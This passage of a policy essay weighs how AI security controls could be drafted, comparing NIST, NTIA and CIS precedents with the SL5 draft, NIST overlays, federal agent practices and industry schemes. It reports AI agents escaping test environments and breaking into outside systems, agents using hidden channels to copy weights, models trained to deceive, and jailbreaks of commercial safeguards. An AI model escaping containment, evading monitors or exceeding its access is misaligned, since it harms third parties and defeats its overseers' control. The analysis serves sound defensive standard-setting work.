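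The SBOM then quickly entered federal policy. An executive order of May 2021 directed NTIA to publish the minimum elements of an SBOM. NTIA asked for comments on 2 June and published the elements on 12 July. It could hardly have moved that fast if participants had not already spent almost three years agreeing on definitions. RAPS, an association for regulatory staff, reported that the US medical regulator, the FDA, later told device makers to include the minimum elements from an October 2021 document of the NTIA process.

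The disclosure work took longer to reach an official rule. In September 2020 CISA issued *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, an order on flaw reports that it had put out for comment the year before. The directive cites the NTIA process as a source of good practice. Since March 2023 federal law has also required makers of connected medical devices to plan for coordinated disclosure, according to 24x7's *FDA Updates Medical Device Cybersecurity Guidance*. Officials clearly found the NTIA texts useful, but it is harder to say whether the rules would have been different without them, since international standards on disclosure already existed.

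The people who wrote the original SBOM documents have since lost some of their influence. In July 2026 CISA replaced the 2021 minimum elements with a new version. *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (Smith, 2026) reports that CISA wrote the new version with the NSA, the FBI and 15 foreign agencies, and drew on more than 90 public comments. Companies and hackers could comment on the draft, but the agencies decided what the final version would say.

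### Is the NIST framework the right model?

NIST names government, industry and academia as the participants in developing its framework. Braun said on Forcepoint's podcast that hackers helped produce it, which is not quite right. Some hackers probably contributed, since the workshops and comment periods were open, but NIST's history describes no role for them as a group. Academics are easier to find in the record because all four in-person workshops took place at universities, though hosting a workshop does not mean they shaped the text.

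The framework is also hard to audit. One outcome in the 2018 version is that an organisation should have processes to receive, analyse and respond to vulnerabilities reported by people inside or outside it, including security researchers. A company with a shared mailbox and a one-page procedure could claim to meet this, and so could one with 20 full-time staff who answer every report within a day. An assessor has no basis in the text for passing one and failing the other.

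CISA's directive cites that outcome and gives agencies specific instructions for meeting it. Each agency had to publish a policy at a fixed address on its main website within 180 days. The policy had to name the systems that outsiders may test, permit anonymous reports and promise not to pursue legal action over good-faith research. It could not restrict testing to US citizens or to people the agency had vetted. Within two years it had to cover every system reachable from the internet. CISA planned to check the websites for policies with an automated scan and then have staff read them. The directive covers the same subject as the outcome, but two assessors should nearly always agree on whether an agency has complied with it.

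So the NIST framework is not auditable as it stands. An assessor can check whether an organisation meets the targets it sets itself, but those may be too easy. The framework works better as an outline for a list of controls. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, from the policy institute IAPS, recommends combining the two for AI. It proposes that NIST or the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, first build consensus on the most important categories of activity and then develop a detailed catalogue of controls for them.

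| Process | Who decided on the text | Part played by hackers | Time to first published result | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | NIST | Free to attend and comment | 12 months | Little, until the organisation sets targets |
| CIS Controls | An NSA team, then volunteers under a series of hosts | Not identified as a group | Unclear | Whether specific safeguards are in place |
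| NTIA on disclosure | Working groups | Helped to draft | 15 months | Whether a company has a policy that follows the template |
| NTIA on SBOMs | Working groups, then NTIA for the minimum elements | Helped to draft | 16 months | Whether the list has the required fields |

Braun in effect wants NIST's process to produce something like the CIS Controls. The histories give some reason to doubt that it will. Hundreds of people from different industries can agree fairly easily that organisations should be able to handle flaw reports, but they will find it harder to agree on specifics such as a web address and a deadline. The CIS list avoided much of this difficulty because a few people with extensive evidence of real weaknesses wrote the first version, and the wider community worked from that.

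A similar order of work looks sensible for AI. A small group that included hackers could write a short first list from known attacks, and open working groups like NTIA's could then revise it. Sager's team, however, had evidence from repeatedly seeing the same flaws in many organisations. The first AI list will rest heavily on judgement unless AI companies and intelligence agencies share some of what they keep secret about attempts to steal weights.

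### Slowness, weak compromises and the cost of taking part

Agencies that decide for themselves are not obviously faster than groups that draft by consensus, although critics of consensus drafting usually begin with its slowness. The NIST and NTIA processes took between 12 and 16 months to publish a first result, which is a long time in AI. CISA took more than nine months to get from its draft directive on flaw reports to the final one. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) took 11 months from draft to publication, according to its version history, although it updated an existing document.

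Adoption can take much longer than drafting. Almost four years passed between the NTIA disclosure documents and CISA's directive. The SBOM elements moved faster because a president ordered them. NTIA (2022) defends the pace by saying that including a wide range of participants "allowed progress without advancing too far too fast." This is reasonable for controls on networks and buildings, which will still be useful in two years. It would not justify delays to a list of known jailbreaks, but no drafting process could keep such a list up to date.

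Another worry is that a text acceptable to everyone will demand little, and the disclosure process offers some support for this. Notes that NTIA published from the December 2015 meeting include a wish to make disclosure programmes a requirement for cyber insurance. A year later the participants issued a survey, a template and a set of guidelines, all voluntary. They had agreed from the outset that no single solution would suit every organisation. But a drafting group cannot give orders to insurers. The vagueness of the NIST framework is not clear evidence either, because the executive order had called for flexibility before any compromise began.

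Drafters can start with a low minimum and raise it later. The SBOM groups deliberately began with a "baseline" and talked of crawling before walking. The 2021 elements contained seven data fields, including each component's name and version. The 2026 revision adds ten more, including the SBOM author's digital signature and a hash of each component, which is a short code calculated from the file. The code changes if anyone alters the file. CISA explains that better tools now allow buyers to ask for more. Drafters can also use tiers, as the CIS implementation groups do. If small organisations cannot manage a demanding safeguard, the drafters can put it in a higher group instead of weakening it. Drafters of AI security standards could do the same with RAND's security levels.

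The strongest objection seems to be that some people can't spare the time to attend. According to NTIA's *Software Component Transparency*, in late 2019 three of the SBOM working groups held an hour-long call every week and a fourth held one every other week. Joining every call took an average of 3.5 hours a week, or about 180 hours a year, not counting time spent reading or writing drafts. The full group also met 13 times between July 2018 and April 2021. A large vendor can assign an employee to this, but a freelance hacker would give up more than four working weeks a year.

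The speakers at the opening meeting came from Oracle, Siemens Healthineers, Veracode, the software company PTC, a large New York hospital and a university-based centre that coordinates flaw reports. None spoke as an independent hacker. This was only one session, though, and neither NIST nor NTIA gives a breakdown of participants that would show who dominated the other sessions.

Both agencies made it easier to attend. NIST broadcast its workshops, and NTIA held many meetings online and let people join a single working group, which would take about 50 hours a year. The disclosure survey also gathered views from hundreds of people who may never have attended a meeting. But answering a survey gives a hacker no say over the final wording. Limiting the number of seats for each interest and paying participants who have no employer backing them would address the problem more directly.

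A standard also needs someone to maintain it after the convener leaves. *Commerce Dept. vulnerability disclosure effort grapples with industry ownership, next steps* (Higgins, 2016) reports that participants in the disclosure process were already discussing in July 2016 how industry could take over. One told Higgins, "It's up to us to drive adoption." The CIS Controls had several hosts before moving permanently to CIS, which has revised them regularly since. An AI standard would need a permanent owner even more, because AI security changes faster.

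### Did working together produce better security?

NTIA said it would judge the SBOM process by how widely organisations put its findings into practice. The process did well by that test. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for instance, now requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. Wide use is a sensible test of whether people accept a standard, but a widely used standard can still be ineffective.

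The best evidence that SBOMs improve security comes from December 2021, when researchers disclosed a serious flaw in log4j, a small logging component inside thousands of programs. NTIA reports that businesses with SBOMs quickly worked out whether and where they were using log4j. The account is believable, since this is how an SBOM should help, but NTIA promoted SBOMs and gave no figures for how much longer businesses without them took.

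In January 2026 the Trump administration withdrew a 2022 policy on the software that agencies buy. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the policy's processes "unproven and burdensome". Agencies may still ask suppliers for an SBOM. The main requirement that Vought removed was a signed statement that a supplier follows certain secure development practices. Those practices came from a different NIST document, so the withdrawal was not a verdict on NTIA's work. Lipner, in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, replied for the industry group SAFECode that its members had not found the statement especially burdensome. The charge of being "unproven" is harder to rebut, both for that policy and for the jointly written texts, because a rebuttal would require comparing break-ins at organisations that did and did not follow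 them.

For Braun's third premise, these cases are encouraging about acceptance but provide little evidence about the quality of the resulting standards. Hospitals and device makers who had quarrelled over liability agreed on a format and tried it out together, which neither could have done alone. AI companies would probably adopt controls more readily if their own engineers had helped to write them. None of the three precedents tested whether such controls would stop more attacks than a list written by NIST or a few good security engineers.

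## The AI security controls drafted so far

Several organisations have already started writing the kind of AI security controls that Braun's four groups would draft together. Two drafts extend NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue: the SL5 Task Force's standard for defending against the most capable states, and NIST's own series for organisations that use or build AI. The British government published a voluntary code of practice in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI then turned it into a standard. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, has an AI Controls Matrix, and HITRUST, a company that began by certifying security in health care, now certifies AI systems.

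Guidance also comes from OWASP, a volunteer community known for its lists of common software flaws, and from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), whose members are mostly technology companies. The most recent federal text is guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA on incidents involving AI agents.

| Text | Who wrote it | Intended users | Unit of requirement | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
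| SL5 standard | Task force staff, with AI companies and security experts | Companies guarding models against top state attackers | 43 controls | Varies; companies certify their own buildings | Version 0.1, March 2026 |
| NIST overlays | NIST staff, with open comment | Organisations that use AI, and developers | Additions to existing controls | Mostly left to the organisation | Outline for one of five use cases |
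| UK code and ETSI standard | British government, then ETSI members | Developers and operators of AI systems | 13 principles, each with provisions | Records and test results | Published, voluntary |
| CSA matrix | Working groups of volunteers | AI and cloud providers, and their customers | 243 control objectives | Questionnaire answers, or an audit | Published July 2025 |
| HITRUST certification | HITRUST | Organisations running AI products | Up to 44 controls | Documents and tests seen by an outside assessor | In use |
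| OWASP lists | Volunteers, including hackers | Software developers and testers | Risks; separately, testable requirements | Test results | Revised periodically |
| CoSAI guidance | Member companies and other contributors | Security teams | Recommendations | None | Published in parts |
| Federal practices on agents | Three US agencies | Companies training or testing AI agents | Ten practices, divided into steps | Outside audits recommended | Version 1.0, voluntary |

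### Who wrote the SL5 standard

The task force started in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. It wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to, but does not ask them to adopt it now. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes about 50 participants in two tracks, though the draft standard counts 100 people in the technical track alone. In the other track, executives from AI companies, data-centre operators, chip providers and government gave general direction.

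Thiergart and colleagues thank 19 people by name, including OpenAI's head of security, four people from Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. The only two people the list identifies with government have left their posts. It gives nobody a university affiliation and describes nobody as an independent hacker, although the technical track included "security researchers". The list was provisional, and the people on it do not necessarily endorse the text.

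All six authors belong to the task force's own team, and they give no rule for settling disagreements with participants. The process therefore looks more like a very good consultation than joint standard-setting. Still, it reached people who know first-hand how the leading companies protect their weights, and few public consultations could reach them.

### What the SL5 standard would require

The draft is an overlay, which adds to and changes an existing NIST control catalogue to suit one kind of system. For each control, Thiergart and colleagues reprint the NIST text and add guidance, so organisations that already use the catalogue can see exactly what is new. For 19 of the 43 controls, they also specify values that NIST left open. Ten of the controls mostly refer readers to NIST's separate supply chain guidance.

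The overlay is also incomplete. Later versions are meant to build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for classified data in the cloud, so the full standard will have many more than 43 controls.

A company that followed the draft would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Isolated "weight enclaves" within that network would hold the protected models and run only code that the company had tested and digitally signed. Nobody could write code interactively inside an enclave. Models that carry out AI research could run their experiments in confined environments elsewhere on the network, under looser rules.

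The buildings would follow US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They would allow no wireless devices, and no windows except where safety codes require them. Visitors would pass through pairs of interlocking doors, and two people with the highest internal clearance would have to be present at all times.

The chips are a harder problem. Models run on specialised processors called accelerators, each attached to an ordinary host computer. The draft requires the accelerator to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators still rely on the host's processor for part of this protection, and vendors do not claim that their commercial designs resist physical attacks. Chip makers need such requirements before they send a design to manufacture, because they cannot add the features afterwards.

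### Testing two of the SL5 controls

Under one NIST control, organisations choose which components should use diverse technology. Thiergart and colleagues name a specific component, the devices that encrypt traffic between sites, and call for "at least two encryptors from different suppliers per inter-facility connection". The devices sit in series, so an eavesdropper has to defeat both. Each must also have passed level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government test of encryption modules.

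An assessor could check this as follows:

1. List every connection between sites from the network diagram, then inspect the cables for any that the diagram omits.
2. Identify the manufacturer of both encryptors at each end.
3. Look up their certificates in NIST's public register.
4. Send test data and capture it after the first encryptor and again after the second. It should be unreadable at both points, and the two captures should differ.

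The control is auditable because two assessors would nearly always reach the same finding, but it has a gap. The draft counts different manufacturers as different suppliers, even if they buy the same encryption chip or software library. Suppose that in a given year an attacker has a 5% chance of holding a working exploit for each device. If the flaws are independent, the chance of defeating both is 0.25%. If one percentage point of the 5% comes from flaws in a shared component, that chance more than quadruples to about 1.2%. The drafters could narrow the gap by requiring each supplier to list its components.

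The second control requires companies to screen all outside data that may contain hidden attacks, such as text meant to corrupt a model during training. It also says that "detection systems must resist adversarial bypass attacks." The draft doesn't specify which attackers, how many attempts or what failure rate is acceptable, all of which an assessor would need to know, and it lets companies set their own detection thresholds. Reliable detection is still an unsolved problem, so a strict assessor would have to fail every company, while a lenient one could pass any company that had bought a detector.

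The surrounding rules are more useful. The company must hold incoming data in a physically separate staging area. It must also record which version of the detector screened which data so that it can rescan the data when detectors improve. An assessor can check the records and try to get an unscreened file past the staging area.

But human reviewers see only data that the detector has flagged or could not process properly, so a poisoned file that the detector confidently passes may get no human review. Reviewing a random sample of the data that passed would not help much, because if one file in a million is poisoned, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of including a poisoned file. The company would learn more by planting poisoned files itself and counting how many the detector passes, although a capable attacker would design files unlike the planted ones.

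### What the SL5 drafters have not settled

Thiergart and colleagues list many open questions, several of which could change what a company builds. For example, they have not decided whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or how much shielding its racks need. They also ask whether accelerators with the required security features will be available in time.

It is also unclear how companies could train a model across several sites, because each enclave must stay within one facility and send its larger transfers on encrypted drives. Companies that train across sites normally exchange updates over fast links many times an hour. The draft suggests carrying updates between sites once a day instead, but calls this speculative. If nobody can make that work, a company would have to choose between meeting level 5 and using a large part of its computing capacity.

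The personnel rules raise legal and practical questions. Thiergart and colleagues want staff in the least sensitive jobs rescreened every 18 months and those in the most sensitive jobs every 13 months. They do not yet know how to give foreign staff an equivalent check, or how far privacy laws in California and Illinois would limit staff monitoring.

Under the draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager certifies that a building meets the rules, whereas government officials normally certify rooms that hold secret intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote the draft, question whether self-certification provides any meaningful assurance. It seems far too weak for a standard meant to stop the most capable states.

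### NIST's control overlays

NIST announced its overlay project in the summer of 2025. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed uses that the project covers: generative AI such as chatbots, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. On 20 October 2026, NIST replaced "AI" in the project's name with "Super Intelligence", as an executive order of 29 September required, but the change did not alter earlier documents.

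Most of the series is for organisations that use AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* cites job applicant screening and credit assessment as examples of predictive AI. Only the volume for developers deals directly with the companies whose weights RAND wanted to protect. NIST plans to base that volume on two of its existing documents, one about secure software development and one about the misuse of powerful models.

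Anyone interested can easily take part through NIST's Slack channel, where they can talk to the project's leaders and comment as the work proceeds. This lets hackers who cannot afford to travel to workshops contribute. However, NIST forbids participants to share proprietary or other sensitive information in the channel, so an AI company cannot use it to describe an attempted theft or a weakness in its own defences. NIST staff also decide what goes into the text.

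In January, NIST (2026) published the most detailed sample so far, an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI. NIST's staff match a catalogue of known attacks on AI to the controls in SP 800-53, identify which controls an organisation should already have in place, and adapt the selected controls to two examples: predicting when machinery will need maintenance, and screening job applicants.

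The outline contains 11 sample controls and names 48 more as candidates. It also assumes that the organisation has already implemented NIST's standard controls for systems of moderate importance, a list several times longer than its own. The full set would be much longer than the short list Braun has in mind.

The samples are also hard to audit. None changes the wording of the NIST requirement, and only one fills in a blank, which sets how often to scan for vulnerabilities. It calls for scans when the system goes into use, after significant changes, and at intervals the organisation chooses. An assessor could check the first, but would have to argue about which changes are significant and accept whatever interval the organisation had picked.

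The other ten add only discussion. For example, on access rights, NIST suggests that organisations "consider" giving each training pipeline its own identity, so an organisation could decide against it without breaching any requirement.

Both NIST's outline and the SL5 draft include a control on preventing the removal of information. The SL5 draft caps outgoing data, which gives an assessor a device to inspect. NIST's staff are more concerned with attackers who extract information by querying a model, and they say only that the frequency of testing may depend on how sensitive the data is.

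The outline was only a sample for discussion at a workshop, and NIST asked for comments on how much detail to include, so participants could have asked for firmer values. But no full draft has followed. NIST originally hoped to publish the first one early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, NIST moved the target to the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended in June 2026. In May, NIST's Victoria Pillitteri promised the predictive overlay for the summer and the agent overlay by early autumn (Washington Technology, *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines*, 2026). In early December, NIST's project page still listed only the outline.

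NIST planned to complete the series in 2027, if it had the resources. That now looks optimistic, since four of the five uses lack even a public outline.

A companion document, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is further along but less specific. It applies the NIST Cybersecurity Framework to AI and appeared as a preliminary draft in December 2025. Two of its nine authors work for NIST and seven for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works mainly for the government. Because it follows the framework, the profile is no easier to audit.

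### The October 2026 practices for AI agents

The three federal agencies wrote their ten practices much faster, after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into real organisations' systems. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that researchers at the companies thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. Security experts said the test environments had lacked basic technical controls and outside monitoring.

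The practices follow an incident from preparation through detection and response to recovery and reporting. The advice specific to agents includes looking for hidden channels they could use to communicate or copy model weights, and expecting them to find and exploit misconfigurations in their environment. NIST, NSA and CISA also ask for records of near-misses. This is sensible because a company that records only successful escapes will learn much more slowly.

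The text needs work as a list of controls. The agencies recommend limiting agents' network access through "a strict allowlist where possible", meaning a list of approved destinations with everything else blocked. An assessor could test an allowlist in minutes, but "where possible" lets a company decide that one was not possible. The drafters could require an allowlist for every agent and make the head of security sign a dated explanation for each exception, so that the assessor would always have either an allowlist or an explanation to check.

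The agencies cite elements of the NIST framework throughout, which helps companies fit the practices into existing security programmes. They wrote the text under their own names and list no outside authors. A NIST workshop on AI incidents in May drew over 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). So officials had heard a wide range of views before the summer's incidents, though the agencies controlled the final wording.

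### The British code, CSA, HITRUST, OWASP and CoSAI

The British code's structure makes it easy for people to see what is expected of them. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. The provisions under each principle assign duties to developers, operators or those who look after data, and distinguish requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). ETSI published a technical specification based on the code in April 2025 and later a European standard, EN 304 223. The European standard is separate from the harmonised standards that carry legal weight under the EU's AI Act.

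Many of the code's provisions lack detail. For example, a developer must test security before release, but an assessor has to judge how much testing is enough. The code is still a better starting point than the NIST framework, because it does specify who must act and whether the action is compulsory.

The first version of CSA's matrix went further, with 243 control objectives in 18 domains, a questionnaire for suppliers and guidelines for auditors. The guidelines matter more than the number of objectives because they help different auditors look for the same things. But 243 objectives are a lot for a small company, and a questionnaire that a supplier fills in alone is much weaker evidence than an audit.

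HITRUST comes closest to the form Braun wants. It selects up to 44 AI controls depending on the system, an outside assessor checks them, and HITRUST reviews the assessor's work before issuing a certificate. An organisation must also obtain one of HITRUST's general security certificates. But the scheme mainly serves organisations that run AI products, and was not designed to protect the weights of a leading model from a foreign intelligence agency. It is also one company's product, so other parties have no particular reason to treat it as the common minimum.

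OWASP gives hackers the largest role. Anyone can contribute to its projects, and many contributors test software for a living. Its best-known AI document ranks the ten most important risks to applications built on language models, with prompt injection at the top. Developers can use the list to see which risks to worry about, but auditors cannot use it to pass or fail an application. OWASP's AI verification project addresses this with testable requirements.

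CoSAI's members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It publishes advice on matters such as securing the software supply chain and preparing defenders. The advice can inform a standard, but CoSAI does not assess whether companies follow it.

These texts overlap considerably. A company that wanted to satisfy CSA, HITRUST and the SL5 drafters would have to document in three formats who can access its models. MOSAIC was formed in April 2026 to coordinate such bodies. A table matching equivalent controls across the texts would save companies some work, but it would not settle which controls belong in the minimum.

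### Which texts come closest to Braun's proposal

None of these texts clearly has all four groups among its authors. The SL5 drafters worked with AI companies and government partners but name no academics or independent hackers. Government staff wrote the NIST outline and the October practices. ETSI's members include companies, public bodies and universities, but hackers have no seats of their own. OWASP is open to individuals from all four groups, but government agencies do not help decide its texts.

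HITRUST's controls and the parts of the SL5 draft that deal with equipment are the most auditable. CSA's matrix can also be audited with the help of its auditing guidelines. Most of the NIST outline and the October practices would need firmer wording before they could be audited. The shortest auditable lists are therefore for either ordinary AI products or defence against the strongest states, which leaves a gap at RAND's levels 2 and 3.

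### Whether it is too early to write standards

Some people think the gap should stay open for now. Once a standard exists, companies build to it, auditors train on it and contracts refer to it, so if the practice behind it was weak, it becomes harder to fix. The AI Security Institute, which wants best practice to come before formal standards, says that recent progress in AI has outpaced several ways of managing its risks, and that some risks now appear during development. A standard that required security tests only before a model's release would not have covered the summer's escapes, which happened during the tests.

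AI security is changing so quickly that an overlay completed on the original schedule would already need revision. The overlay project relies on the 2025 edition of NIST's catalogue of attacks, but in November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that concentrates on agents and adds an index of attacks against them.

Supporters of early standards can answer that standards are normally revised. Pillitteri accepted that standards cannot keep pace with AI, and said NIST would issue its overlays one after another so that lessons from one draft could improve the others. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly recommends agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening them as capabilities grow. OpenAI would benefit from minimum standards that also bound its competitors, but the argument does not depend on OpenAI's motives.

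A promise to revise a standard is useful only if the organisation making it can revise on time. A text that takes 18 months to update will be out of date for much of its life, and NIST has not published a first overlay on time. A standard would be more credible with a fixed review date and a rule that each control lapses unless the drafters renew it.

It also matters which developers' practices the standard adopts, because their safeguards differ in strength. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each and got both models to assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It then published a minimum standard made up entirely of defences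 that developers already use.

A minimum like this copies the existing practice of the stronger companies and would require the weaker ones to catch up. The experiment covers only four models at one point in time, and it does not show that the better safeguards would withstand a more determined attacker. But it suggests that waiting has a downside, because at least two major companies were not using protections that were already available.

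The objection hardly applies to much of ordinary security. McKinney and Python (2026), writing for the digital rights group EFF, point out in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that good practices for preventing AI break-ins have existed for a long time. Limiting access and blocking unnecessary network connections do not need several more years of study. Their point can also support having no new AI standard, if companies would follow the old ones. But events this summer showed that leading companies did not always do so, and a short list would make it easier to hold them to the basics.

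The SL5 drafters have a different reason for starting early. A company cannot quickly put up a shielded building or obtain a redesigned chip. If it waits until practice has settled, it may miss the task force's target of 2028 or 2029. This is a strong argument for publishing requirements now, but it weakens the reassurance that they can be revised later. The drafters can easily change the text, but if they decide that each enclave needs its own building, a company that has already built separate rooms will have wasted a lot of money.

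Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection are easy to change, so a standard can require frequent testing and leave the methods open. For buildings and chips, which are harder to change, drafters should commit early only where they are confident, and otherwise recommend designs that leave room for change, such as a site with space for a separate enclave building.

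## What AI companies and governments bring to the drafting

AI companies and government agencies have written or advised on most of the AI security drafts so far. Both have knowledge that a standard needs and nobody else can supply, but their interests could also distort the standard, so it matters which roles they have in the drafting.

### What only the companies know

Outsiders cannot see which models a company runs internally. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, lists several kinds that the public rarely or never gets to use. Staff use "helpful-only" versions, which have no built-in safeguards, for research and safety tests. Researchers train "model organisms" to cheat or deceive in order to study this behaviour. Other versions are better at hacking or refuse less often, and are available only to vetted security professionals.

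A thief might well prefer one of a company's internal models to its public model. Without the companies' help, drafters could easily consider only released models and leave the internal ones out of the standard. The essay proposes that each company keep an inventory of its internal models and screen every one for risk. An assessor could compare this inventory with the models running on the company's servers.

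Companies also know how much of a burden a control would be, and much of that burden is lost research time. Suppose a standard allows only digitally signed code to run near the weights. If a colleague needs 20 minutes to check and sign each experiment, a researcher who starts 30 experiments a week loses ten hours. If software signs the code after a few automatic tests, the researcher loses almost no time. The company's engineers can best judge which is realistic, but they may exaggerate to avoid the inconvenience, so drafters should ask for the records of a trial rather than an estimate.

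AI companies have to put the controls in place, and they hold the logs of any security incidents. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already exchange information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Meserole (2026), its executive director. The forum has also allocated more than $10 million for security research and evaluations. Drafters would need some of the same threat information, in a form that doesn't identify victims or help future attackers.

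AI companies largely decide what outsiders learn. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the testing organisation METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that OpenAI tightly controls who can examine its unreleased models, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. He said investigators may publish some findings, such as those about potentially catastrophic risks, but nondisclosure agreements restrict the rest. Drafters who see only what companies choose to release will write controls for the incidents they know about and miss others.

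### Do companies spend too little on security?

Braun's first premise was that AI companies spend less on security than the risk to others warrants. Some made-up figures show how this could happen even at a well-run company. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 2%. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion, the safeguard saves it an average of $30 million a year, which is less than the safeguard costs. If the theft would also do $2 billion of damage to other people, the safeguard prevents a further $60 million of expected harm a year. The total benefit then exceeds the cost, but the company has no commercial reason to buy the safeguard.

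The real difference between private and public losses could be larger, because a company whose weights are stolen still has its own copy. If a foreign agency quietly used the stolen model for espionage, the developer might lose very little.

Competition makes the problem worse. Mitch and colleagues point out that companies racing to build better models may see security as a costly delay, and that each has less reason to accept it if it thinks its rivals won't. They cite former employees of leading AI companies who described a lax approach to safety and security. A common standard helps with this problem because every company would accept the delay at the same time.

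The counter-argument is that AI companies already have excellent reasons to guard their models, which are their most valuable asset. OpenAI's funding round in March 2026 valued the company at $852 billion, and much of that depends on rivals not having its models. The leading companies can afford good security staff, and several have published frameworks in which they promise stronger protection as their models become more capable. This argument is fairly convincing for theft by a competitor or a criminal gang. It is much weaker for theft by a state that does not plan to sell a rival product, and for harm that a company's own agents do to others.

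The published frameworks are also voluntary. In 2025, Mitch and colleagues found that the frameworks differed notably in how companies assessed a model's capabilities, their thresholds for tightening security and the controls they planned.

### How secure the companies are

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the security of the leading companies at roughly RAND's level 3, which should stop crime syndicates and disgruntled employees. That is higher than an estimate by Gekker and colleagues from the same year, which implied that companies had not yet reached level 3. The essay draws on company documents, which may describe a control without showing that it works, and press reports, which mostly cover failures. These sources cannot settle which level the companies have reached.

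The documents show some progress beyond level 3. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report described a system that lets only approved programs run, which is one of RAND's level 4 measures. It also described limits on outgoing data, but Anthropic enforced these in the network, while level 4 calls for hardware enforcement.

AI companies have also had security failures. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system revealed Anthropic's Mythos Preview model before the company meant to announce it, and later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the same day that Anthropic opened it to a limited set of users. According to a letter from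 Rep. Latta's office, this last incident was not a theft of weights. It is therefore weak evidence of how well Anthropic guards the weights, but it does show that the company failed to control access to the model.

This summer's escapes from test environments are the best evidence for the first premise, because the break-ins affected other organisations. In October two senators wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. That figure includes models bypassing safeguards or behaving unexpectedly in other ways, so it is not a count of break-ins.

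Many of the missing controls, such as blocking unnecessary network connections, were cheap compared with training a model, so underinvestment may not fully explain their absence. Haste and inattention would explain it at least as well as a calculation about who bears the loss. The cause determines whether companies need reminders about safeguards they forgot or penalties for safeguards they decided against.

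The premise looks right for protection against hostile states and for harm to third parties, but it is more doubtful for ordinary theft. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much more companies should spend.

### Drafters who set their own bar

A company that helps write a standard can push for weak requirements, or for requirements that it already meets and its competitors do not. A large developer with its own data centres might support a rule that model weights must stay on hardware the developer owns, which would exclude every start-up that rents. The Technology Policy Institute (2026), commenting on NIST's plans for agent security, warned that compliance costs fall harder on smaller firms. So even when large companies support a demanding control, drafters should ask who would be unable to comply.

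The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee, JTC 21, that writes the standards meant to support the EU's AI Act. *Bias Baked In* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, found that more than half of the committee's roughly 140 members worked for companies or consultancies, and only about one in ten came from civil society. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it has a clear point of view, and a count of members does not show whose arguments prevailed. National standards bodies also cast the formal votes. But the imbalance is still a concern because the people who attend the meetings write the text that others vote on.

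Assessors have a different conflict, since they earn more if a standard requires more assessment. *AI Security Priorities*, the agenda by Gekker and colleagues, has an unusually frank disclosure statement. Three authors work for Irregular, a security testing firm, and two of them co-founded it and hold shares in it. The statement acknowledges that recommendations on red-teaming specifications, auditing protocols, public investment and wider AI security standards match what Irregular sells. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents, and the agenda recommends work on controlling agents. The statement does not mention Palo Alto Networks, a large security vendor that employs a further author.

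The agenda ranks specifications for top-tier red teaming as the second most cost-effective priority. The rankings came from leaders in industry, government and civil society, which is some protection against bias. But Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop, and the choice of questions can affect the ranking. RAND, whose staff co-wrote the agenda, gave the full disclosure to peer reviewers with no financial interest in the outcome. It asked them whether the method could favour the conflicted authors and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

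These are good precautions for a research paper. A standard has more direct financial consequences, so its drafters should go further. For example, a firm that sells audits can help by explaining what auditors can check, but it should not vote on how often companies must buy an audit.

### Antitrust law and agreements between rivals

Rival AI companies that agree on security requirements have to consider antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of the justification. They usually judge standard-setting under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

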